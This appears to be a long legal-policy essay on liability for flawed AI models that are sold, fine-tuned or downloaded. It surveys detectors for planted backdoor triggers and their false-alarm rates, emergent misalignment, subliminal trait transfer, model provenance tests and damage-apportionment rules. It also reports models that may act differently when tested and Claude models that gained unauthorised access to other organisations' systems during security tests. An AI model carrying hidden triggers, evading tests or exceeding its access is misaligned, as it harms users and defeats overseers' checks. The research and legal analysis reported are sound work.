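The evidence on false alarms is stronger for *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-ons for image-generating models by running through the whole vocabulary. In each setting tested, it flagged none of the 120 clean add-ons. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which is for models that write by filling in blanks, had false-positive rates of 5.2 to 7.6 per cent on clean models.

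If planted triggers are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even when it wrongly flags few clean models. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a download site has a trigger, and a scanner catches all of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Scanning 1,000 models would produce one correct alarm and about 50 false ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 2 per cent chance of containing a trigger. After an alarm, a buyer should run a second, different test before cancelling the purchase.

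The search is slower without the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds on tampered models and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean ones. If every round were independent, 100 rounds would catch about 89 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flag about 16 per cent of clean ones. In practice the results varied a lot, and the detection rate for one model was 7 per cent per round. Both false alarms came from innocent mentions of surveillance, so the method probably depended on recognising particular words, and a buyer wouldn't know which words to look for.

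Collecting a model's random output is less promising. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random samples from a model with a planted trigger was related to the hidden behaviour, and using that sample as a prompt would not have triggered that behaviour.

Buyers can also watch for triggers after the purchase. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's answers with the predictions of a smaller companion model, because the companion usually fails to predict a triggered answer. In the main experiments, at most 0.3 per cent of triggered questions looked normal by this test. The method is less reliable when a trigger works only some of the time. It also needs a companion that the buyer can trust, which the buyer may not have if both models come from the same seller.

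In all these experiments, researchers looked for triggers that they or other researchers had planted. The hit rates therefore apply to known kinds of trigger and could be much lower for one that an attacker planted in a different way.

### What an outside reviewer could conclude

Hidden behaviour can also arise by accident in training, and a reviewer then has no correct answer to check their findings against. Anthropic's dealings with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, are probably the best evidence of what a well-qualified outsider can establish.

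Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed serious misalignment that was present throughout a model's behaviour. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report was more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which it acknowledged might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expected.

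Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

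The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, much as a buyer might work from a seller's confidential summary. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who had read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

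METR had much more access for a second review in November, on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two, while the private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

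Extra access left some questions open because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other people can't properly check the conclusions. A buyer relying on a published review like this would have the same difficulty.

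A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about the alignment tests for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. METR's confidence in that model rested partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. A buyer can get that kind of evidence only for a model that many people have already used.

A model with a clean record may also have been involved in an incident that nobody has found yet. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company noticed only in August, while collecting material for METR. They contained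 a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident had already happened when METR reviewed that model in March. After the August discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap in Anthropic's records. The company had overlooked the platforms that contractors use to rate its models, and later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind existed. Few sellers will have searched their records as thoroughly as Anthropic did, and a failing start-up may not have kept its records.

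### What buyers now ask for

Lawyers who advise on AI acquisitions have begun to ask for more than the usual software checks. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026), three lawyers at Quarles & Brady report that buyers increasingly demand a "pedigree log" of every dataset and every set of fine-tuned weights. Some buyers negotiate a right to cancel the deal if an audit can't confirm where the model came from.

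The main worry behind these requests is copyright. The lawyers cite the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion and destroy datasets that allegedly infringed authors' rights. A pedigree log is a sensible protection against buying a model that a court might restrict or order destroyed, but a buyer can learn little from it about how the model treats a distressed teenager.

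Reed Smith goes further in a 2026 client alert, advising buyers to obtain the right to test the model for hidden triggers before closing, along with access to test logs, evaluation records and internal messages about the model's behaviour. It also recommends that the seller disclose any unexplained behaviour and promise that it has tested the model adversarially and that the model has no hidden mechanism likely to detect a test and act differently during it, even one that arose by accident in training.

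The last promise is useful because a seller can break it unknowingly, which gives the buyer a claim for its losses even though neither party could have found the mechanism. But the promise does not reveal the hazard. Reed Smith suggest keeping part of the price in escrow for 18 to 24 months to secure claims over AI risks, but a rare trigger may not appear in that time. Reed Smith also accept that due diligence may not detect sophisticated deception.

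These are recommendations, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many buyers follow them. Tobey, Fulton and Darling observe in *Don't let your AI become a deal breaker* that deal teams tend to sort technical problems into familiar categories: intellectual property, privacy and security, and commercial contracts. A tendency to give dangerous medical advice doesn't fit neatly into any of them. A team organised this way could complete its checklist without anyone talking to the model at length.

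Buyers in bankruptcy usually get less protection. Because Character.AI's promises to Smirks and Pangs expire at closing, the buyer would have little recourse if the records turned out to be wrong.

### Which hazards an inquiry finds

For hazards in a model, the results of a reasonable inquiry would probably look like this:

| Hazard | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and publicly reported incidents | Found | A search of public sources |
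| Harmful behaviour that is common in ordinary use | Found | Long test conversations with the intended users in mind |
| Unlawfully obtained training data | Found only with the seller's records | Data logs and licences |
| Failed tests, complaints and private incident reports | Found only with the seller's records | Whether the seller kept them and hands them over |
| Trigger planted during fine-tuning | Missed by conversation, sometimes found by a scan | Access to the weights, and ideally to the original model |
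| Trigger planted in the original training data | Usually missed | Whether it resembles the kinds that scanners can detect |
| Harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations | Usually missed | Luck, or a very large number of users |

The seller's records are most valuable for hazards that the seller noticed but the buyer's tests could miss. If a developer once saw its chatbot encourage self-harm and wrote a report, the buyer can learn about the problem in ten minutes, while months of testing might not reveal it. Records help much less with hazards that the seller never noticed, although the training data may still contain clues, as it did for Anthropic's teams in 2025.

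A hazard's place in the table can change. A scan that works only on small models today may become routine in a few years and make it easy to find a trigger that a buyer could not have found in 2025.

### What this means for a careful-buyer defence

A careful-buyer defence makes sense for hazards that an inquiry can find. It should not protect a buyer that never searched for lawsuits or held a long conversation with the chatbot. For a model, the inquiry should therefore include tests, which Superfund's version does not require.

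Some hazards appear only in the seller's records, such as test logs and incident reports. If the seller refuses to provide them and the buyer goes ahead anyway, courts should presume that the buyer was careless unless it shows that its own tests made up for the missing records. Having asked for the records should not excuse the buyer, since it could have walked away or paid less. If the records no longer exist, as may happen after a bankruptcy, the buyer should have to test more, because missing records are a warning sign.

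The defence is harder to justify for hazards that an inquiry usually misses. It would excuse almost every careful buyer, and requiring more tests would add cost and false alarms without making users much safer. The defence would still give buyers a reason to look for hazards, but that does not justify making a person injured by an undetectable trigger bear the whole loss.

A buyer that scans a model and gets a warning can no longer claim it had no reason to know of the hazard, even though the warning is probably false. If the law treated every warning as knowledge, cautious lawyers would advise against scanning. The law should instead specify what the buyer must do next, such as run a second test, record the result and monitor the model more closely in use. A buyer that took these steps would keep its protection if the warning turned out to be correct.

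Care after the purchase should include scanning the weights again when a better detector appears, which costs little compared with buying the model.

The EU's defence for undiscoverable flaws is stricter, because a company could make every inquiry expected of a reasonable buyer and still fall short of the most advanced knowledge. A detector published in an academic paper might defeat the defence, but courts would have to decide whether a method that works on a few small models makes a flaw in a large one discoverable.

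### Downloaders of open weights

Someone who downloads a model has no seller to question or hold to a promise, but does have the weights, which customers of a hosted chatbot don't get. A downloader can scan the weights, use the more effective questioning tools from AuditBench, and test the model without limit. If the model is a fine-tuned version of another open model, the downloader can often get the original too and compare them.

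A downloader can't make up for missing records, but the publisher of the weights could provide them. A careful-buyer rule would therefore work better if publishers had to release their test results and disclose known incidents with the model. A company choosing between two open models would then have a reason to prefer the one with better documentation. If no records are available, a company that plans to serve the public should test more thoroughly or choose another model.

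A download site or a public agency could scan each model once and publish the result with the method's known error rates, so that thousands of downloaders don't have to repeat the same scan. Downloaders would then need to test a model only for their own use and after they change it.

The outcome for Company C would depend on the kind of flaw A left in the model. If the model often gave dangerous advice about medicines, C should have noticed during ordinary testing and would have no defence. If A had seen the problem and recorded it, C's position would depend on whether B received those records and published them. If the flaw was a trigger that a stranger had planted in A's training data, C could have scanned the weights and questioned the model for weeks, then launched its service without finding it.

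## Can harm be traced to the original model or a later change?

After an injury, C will probably argue that the flaw was already in A's model, while anyone defending A will blame C's fine-tuning. A court has to decide which is right if C should pay only for what it changed, or if C relies on the EU directive's defence for a flaw in a part that its modification did not affect. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the most obvious evidence, the content and amount of the fine-tuning data, does not reliably show where a flaw came from.

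### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the code was still insecure but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so a reviewer could not have predicted from the code alone which model would become misaligned.

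Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with other narrow data, such as risky financial advice. To get examples that no AI had written, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and so did training on the most upvoted ones, though less severely. This is only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that a company can damage a model with data that looks respectable.

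Such changes are tiny by the EU's measure, training compute, which for a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning would cover 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.00003 per cent of the original compute. A modifier normally becomes a provider at one-third of the original compute, about a million times more.

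The number of new weights can also be tiny. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier set-up that produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of low-rank adaptation. For a table of weights with 14,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter needs one number per row and one per column, or 19,000 in all. The model in that paper has about 14 billion weights. A compute threshold can't separate harmless fine-tuning from this kind.

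The original developer may still have contributed to the harm. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions, from before any safety training. On the two larger question sets, both versions tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of about 0.30. That accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation (0.30 squared), so other factors explain most of it. But A's safety training may have hidden, without removing, some of the behaviour that C's fine-tuning brings out.

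### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. In another test the teacher was misaligned, and its student gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time after training only on numbers.

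Follow-up papers differ on when this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained each student model on 10,000 number lists. In one model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent with the most favourable adapter size, but the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the hidden instructions that chatbot companies place before a conversation. When the researchers removed the instructions used in training, the share was only 12.9 per cent. A company that tested its model under one set of instructions and launched it under another could miss the trait.

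*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this. Its experiments, on models without chat training, found the effect without adapters and between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two model families, Qwen and OLMo. The largest rise it measured between them, for dogs, was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) may reconcile some of these results. It reports that transfer is most consistent between models with a common ancestor, but can cross between families when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

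*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more serious than a harmless fondness for wolves can pass from teacher to student models in the same way. One student acquired a backdoor from number lists that contained none of the names or French text the backdoor involved. Another student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent, though students never matched their teachers.

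This matters for liability because companies often fine-tune on text that another AI has written. Suppose C trains A's model on answers from a model owned by Company D, and a hidden flaw in D's model passes to C's version. C introduced the flaw, but it could have read every line of its training data without noticing. The fine-tuning compute would again be far too small to make C a provider. To shift some of the loss to D, C would need to show where the flaw came from, perhaps long after deleting the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that might help, which identifies such traits from the original model and the adapter that fine-tuning produced, without the training data.

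### Running the harmful case on both versions

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a copy of the base model, the model as it was before customisation. After an incident, investigators can give both versions the same input. If the base model doesn't misbehave under standard test conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customiser. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model generates a false accusation of misconduct against a law professor because its new training data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. The base model wasn't trained on those reports, so comparing the two versions should quickly show whether the fault came from fine-tuning.

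Most cases will be less clear, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose investigators put 1,000 test conversations to each version. A's model fails 2 of them and C's fails 20. At A's failure rate, C's version would have failed only 2, so 18 of its 20 failures are in excess of the base rate:

(20 − 2) ÷ 20 = 90 per cent

Two failures are too few to estimate the excess share precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 98 per cent. With 10,000 conversations per version and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to about 84 to 94 per cent.

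Even a precise figure would not give the probability that C's fine-tuning caused this user's injury. Her conversation may have been unlike the average test. If investigators reran her exact conversation 1,000 times and got 30 harmful answers from A's model and 40 from C's, the excess share would be only 25 per cent. The 90 per cent figure could also be too low, because C's fine-tuning might have fixed both of A's failures and created 20 new ones. C would then have caused all 20. Investigators should therefore compare the versions conversation by conversation as well as in total.

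The difference could decide a lawsuit, because a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. In cases about toxic chemicals, some American courts have looked for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk, since more than half of the cases among exposed people are then beyond what the normal rate would produce. C's tenfold increase across all the tests would easily meet that threshold, but the increase from 30 to 40 on the user's own conversation would not.

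Long conversations are harder to rerun. The user's later messages responded to what C's version had told her, and the conversation might have gone differently from the start with A's model. Investigators can give A's model the transcript up to the harmful answer and see how it responds, but that doesn't show whether the user would have reached that point with A's model. They could simulate the user with another AI, but they would have to guess how she would have reacted.

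The comparison also gives C all the blame for a flaw that neither company would have caused alone. To see A's part in it, investigators would have to apply C's fine-tuning to somebody else's model:

| Model | Failures per 1,000 before C's fine-tuning | Failures per 1,000 after it |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 2 | 20 |
| A similar model from another developer | 2 | 5 |

In this invented case, C's data added 3 failures to the other model and 18 to A's, so A's model was easier to damage. Real models also differ in this way. Betley and colleagues found stronger emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and one Qwen model than in others. C still chose the data, but a court might reasonably ask whether A should have tested how its model responded to ordinary fine-tuning, or at least warned people about the risk.

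None of these tests is possible if nobody has the base model. In the case of A, B and C, the original weights survive because B published them. If A had only rented out access through its own servers, the base model might have disappeared with the company. Storing weights is cheap compared with training them, so requiring modifiers to keep any base model they have would cost little. They should also keep their own version, the hidden instructions, the settings and any documents the model used, because each can change an answer. If a modifier never holds the weights, the duty to keep them would have to fall on the developer that hosts them.

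### Proving which model another was built on

A comparison is useful only if investigators know which base model to use, and a company may not want to disclose it. Researchers have developed tests that check for signs that two models are related.

The simplest test needs only the access an ordinary customer has. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes such a test. It gives a suspect model and its suspected parent the same random, unfinished phrases and counts how often both choose the same next word. It then repeats the count with unrelated models in place of the parent. If the parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than any unrelated model does, the test declares a match. In trials on more than 600 small models, 90 to 95 per cent of the declared matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true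 matches. Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can defeat it.

In *Stemma* (2026), Zhang, Safronov and Martin use multiple-choice questions to test whether two models are related. They choose questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives, much as a teacher might detect copying from shared mistakes. In one example, a related model gave the same answers as the original on 39 of 40 such questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

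At the same false-positive rate, the next-word test found 19.4 per cent. That gap exaggerates the test's weakness, because many of the comparisons used one prompt format for the original model and another for the suspect model. When both used plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6 per cent and Stemma found 89.8 per cent.

A 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable when there are already grounds for suspicion, but in a blind search of thousands of chatbots, as in a scan for rare triggers, most matches could be false. The researchers warn against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement, and they did not test it against a company trying to evade it.

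Courts would probably prefer a test whose error rate is known exactly. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, based on the fact that models retain text from late in their training better than text from early on. If A shuffled its training data at random, an unrelated model could match that order only by luck. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six, the probability of so strong a match by luck was at most about one in 100 million.

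The test requires the original developer's record of what data the model was trained on and in what order. Companies that sue over a stolen model will have that record, but in the invented case it may have disappeared with A. A buyer should therefore ask for the training log even if it doesn't plan to retrain the model.

Proof that C built its chatbot on A's model also does not show whether the harmful answer came from A's training or C's.

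### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its announcement did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but this came out within a few hours. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery. It quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as admitting that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

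Moonshot did not object, and said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced that Cursor had used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership. About a week after the launch, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base and described two stages of further training, first on a large body of text, mostly code, and then by trial and error on programming tasks.

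Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which might give a different ratio, but Cursor's compute would probably still be well over the threshold. The compute test would therefore have worked here, but outsiders could not have applied it on launch day because Cursor had not disclosed that there was an earlier model.

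The model's name was found in the network traffic by luck, and Cursor quickly stopped it from appearing there. It might have been hard to identify the original model with a provenance test, since Cursor had retrained it far more heavily than most of the fine-tuned models in the published experiments. The problem goes well beyond Cursor. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) cites an audit in which only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved a proper notice for the model they used. Customers who use a model through a hosting company may never see its licence.

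In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. Anyone harmed by a flaw in Composer 2 would now face a chain of four companies: Moonshot, Fireworks, Cursor and SpaceX. Requiring companies to name the base model at launch would cost them almost nothing, and an injured person would not have to rely on a stranger using a network tool to identify it.

### Dividing the bill

A court with evidence of who contributed what must still decide how to use that evidence. Suppose the injured user lost €300,000, and the court accepts that C's fine-tuning accounts for 90 per cent of the risk and A's original model for 10 per cent.

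| Rule | Both can pay | Only C can pay | Only A can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | €300,000 from either, who can then recover the other's share | €300,000 from C | €300,000 from A |
| Proportional | €270,000 from C and €30,000 from A | €270,000 from C | €30,000 from A |
| All or nothing, on what is more likely | €300,000 from C | €300,000 from C | Nothing |

Proportional liability looks fairest to the companies, and it gives each of them a reason to reduce its own share of the risk. But if one company no longer exists, the user bears that company's share of the loss. Unless both companies can pay, the user also bears the loss from any mistake in dividing liability between them.

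Proportional shares make more sense across many claims than in a single one. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, even though the women could not tell which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer would pay in proportion to its market share, so over thousands of cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had done. If C's chatbot injured 200 people, the same reasoning would make A responsible for about 20 of the injuries, without anyone having to identify which ones.

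Superfund law imposes joint and several liability by default, but a company can reduce its bill by proving a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) shows how rough that basis can be. Brown & Bryant, a farm chemical distributor, had contaminated a site in Arvin, California, over 28 years. Two railway companies owned part of the site. By 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million there, and Brown & Bryant was insolvent.

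The trial judge worked out the railways' share from three figures, which the full opinion on FindLaw sets out:

- Their land made up 19 per cent of the site.
- Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45 per cent of the time it was in business.
- The two chemicals that mattered on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up.

Multiplying 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 gives 0.056, which the judge rounded up to 6 per cent. He then increased that by half to allow for errors, making 9 per cent, or $720,000 on a bill of $8 million.

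An appeals court thought the evidence too imprecise and made the railways liable for everything. The Supreme Court restored the 9 per cent share. It acknowledged that the two-thirds figure had weaker support, but the allowance for errors had cancelled that figure out, since 19 per cent of 45 per cent is about 9 per cent without it. Justice Ginsburg dissented because neither side had argued for this calculation, and she would have given the governments a chance to respond to it. The CCB Journal notes that the government had to bear the bankrupt operator's share.

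The arithmetic depends on a measure that reflects the harm. The government's lawyers objected that nobody had shown the harm to be proportional to the amount of chemicals from each source, and the same objection applies to compute. C did about 1 per cent of the total training, so it would pay about €3,000 if the €300,000 were split according to compute, but €270,000 if it were split according to the test results. Emergent misalignment is a strong reason to prefer the tests, because it shows that a very small amount of training can do a lot of harm.

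Pollution is also easier to divide than an injury. Half as much contamination may cost roughly half as much to clean up, but a death caused by a dangerous answer can't be divided that way. The common-law rule behind *Burlington Northern* makes each company liable for the whole harm when there is no reasonable basis for dividing it. It is probably best to let an injured user recover everything from any company whose contribution she can prove, and then use the base-model comparison to divide the cost between the companies. The companies should have to prove how the cost should be divided, as the railways did, because they decide which model versions and training records to keep.

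## Who can pay, and who is led to take care?

A user who proves that Company A's training caused an injury still collects nothing if A has no money left. A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages it owes, or no longer exists. A company that expects to be judgment-proof also has less reason to prevent the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the theory. Someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect more. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the harm and y the person's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

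x + p(x)L

but under strict liability, a person who owns less than L and is indifferent to risk minimises

x + p(x)y

and therefore takes too little care. Such a person may also start a risky business whose expected harm is greater than its benefits.

Suppose a start-up has $2 million, and its chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm. Tests costing $180,000 would reduce the chance to 2 per cent, preventing $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the start-up skips the tests because it can lose only its $2 million, so cutting the risk by 8 percentage points saves it just $160,000. Under negligence, a company that runs the tests a court would expect owes nothing. Testing then removes the whole 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million, which is worth $200,000, so the start-up runs the tests.

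Shavell shows more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence. This favours a careful-buyer rule, at least where a court can tell which tests a careful company would have run. But the rule does not help with the poorest companies. The start-up would skip the tests under either rule if it had only $1 million.

Even a rich company becomes judgment-proof, with no assets left to pay damages, if its owners sell the model, share out the money and dissolve the company. Its wealth when it decides whether to test the model may therefore make no difference.

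### Evidence from hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies avoid paying damages by moving dangerous work into small firms. They studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, which give a company time to move its assets out of claimants' reach. Using a regression on US data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors.

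The number of new firms does not show why people founded them, and other research complicates the result. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state clean-up laws, found that strict liability reduced accidental pollution releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number. *Growing Out of Trouble* found nearly the opposite of splitting off the dangerous part of a business. Companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak.

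The AI industry has something like the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins describe. According to the families' lawyers, Character.AI's founders left Google because it would not release their chatbot, and then released one from a much smaller company. This moved the risk to a company with less money, but it isn't evidence that Google arranged the move to avoid liability. Chatbot injuries can appear within months, so a developer has less time to move assets than an asbestos manufacturer had, though an AI start-up may last only a few years.

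The evidence on parent companies is stronger. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's polluted site only if it ran the site itself. Some regional appeals courts had previously held parents liable for controlling the subsidiary, or just for being able to control it. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions, where the ruling gave parents new protection, with plants in regions where the rule was already narrow. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they compared plants with the same parent or the same chemicals.

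In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 per cent at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so the plants apparently polluted more because they spent less on prevention. The effects were concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

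This probably carries over to AI fairly well. A company can cut safety testing, like pollution control, without selling less of its product. SpaceX kept xAI as a separate subsidiary when it bought the company, so SpaceX has the kind of protection that *Bestfoods* strengthened. The size of the effect may not carry over, though. Factories report their emissions to the EPA every year, but AI companies do not have to report how much they spend looking for flaws, so nobody could easily repeat the study for them.

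Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* associates each added layer of corporate hierarchy with a 39 per cent increase in the degree of toxic emissions. This larger figure deserves less weight because the layers may not have caused the pollution. Companies may add layers because they expect to pollute.

### Whether protecting buyers helped

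Supporters of Superfund's purchaser protections expected them to bring more sales and cleaner land. The evidence for this is surprisingly indirect.

If a buyer's liability only lowered the price of land, the land would still sell. Resources' *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Industrial Real Estate Development* gives the example of a property that would be worth $100,000 clean, needs $20,000 of clean-up, and sells for $80,000. A sale at that price requires everyone to know about the contamination and to be fairly sure of the clean-up cost.

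Sigman (2009), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, used changes in state law between 1989 and 2000 to test whether land prices fall enough to offset the whole liability. Where states imposed joint and several liability, industrial land in central cities was 16 to 26 per cent cheaper. Vacancy rates there were also roughly 40 per cent higher (about four percentage points, on an average near 10 per cent), so some land went unsold despite the discount. Strict liability had no clear effect on prices or vacancy rates. Local estate agents estimated both figures, and one of the main price results lost statistical significance when Sigman added economic controls.

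Sigman gives several reasons why a discount may not be enough. The seller may know more than the buyer, a sale may lead the authorities to contamination they would have missed, and the seller may be judgment-proof. *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* adds that a sale creates another defendant, and that the government recovers substantially more when there are more defendants, which works like a tax on selling.

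That research shows that liability can deter buyers, but it doesn't show that the 2002 exemption attracted them. Ten years after Congress created the exemption, Mondaq's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense* concluded that it had not delivered on its promise. Clean-up itself has measurable benefits. Haninger found that nearby property values rose by 4.9 to 11.1 per cent after clean-ups under the federal Brownfields Program, but that programme pays for clean-ups, so the finding doesn't test what buyer protection achieves.

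*Redeploying dirty assets* (Chen, 2025) provides direct evidence from pollution. It found that exempting purchasers from liability for past contamination reduced toxic emissions and bankruptcy risk and raised companies' value. The fall in emissions came from companies with weaker finances and fewer assets. In Shavell's terms, the exemption increased y, because polluted land became easier to sell and its owners therefore had more to lose.

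An earlier poster by the same researcher, Chen's *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, reported the opposite effect, with the exemption increasing ground pollution by 14 to 25 per cent at companies that had recently broken the terms of their loans. Lenders to those companies had less reason to prevent contamination once it did less damage to the land's resale value. The published article is probably the better guide, but a result that changes direction between two study designs is not a firm basis for a new AI law.

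Chen's result also depends on a feature of Superfund that AI lacks. A landowner who polluted a site remains liable after selling it, even if the buyer is exempt. If A could sell a flawed model to an exempt buyer and then dissolve, the exemption would raise A's sale price without giving A more to lose from the flaw. A sale also may not improve how anyone behaves. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure, and pollution did not fall afterwards.

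### When the buyer's liability reaches the seller

A buyer's liability can still make the seller careful if it lowers the sale price. Suppose A is selling a business that is worth $50 million if its AI model has no flaw. An untested model has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that will cause $40 million of harm after the sale, so the expected harm is $8 million. A could find and remove any flaw by spending $1 million on tests.

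| The buyer | Price if A tested | Price if A did not | What testing adds to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable, able to pay, and able to check whether A tested | $50m | $42m | $8m |
| Liable and able to pay, but unable to check | $42m | $42m | Nothing |
| Liable and able to check, but with only $2m left when claims arrive | $50m | $49.6m | $0.4m |
| Not liable | $50m | $50m | Nothing |

A spends the $1 million on testing only in the top row. If buyers can't check, A gains nothing by testing, so buyers assume nobody has tested and offer every seller $42 million. This is a serious problem for latent hazards. Test logs that an outsider can verify would move a sale from the second row to the top one, so requiring sellers to keep them may do as much for safety as changing who is liable.

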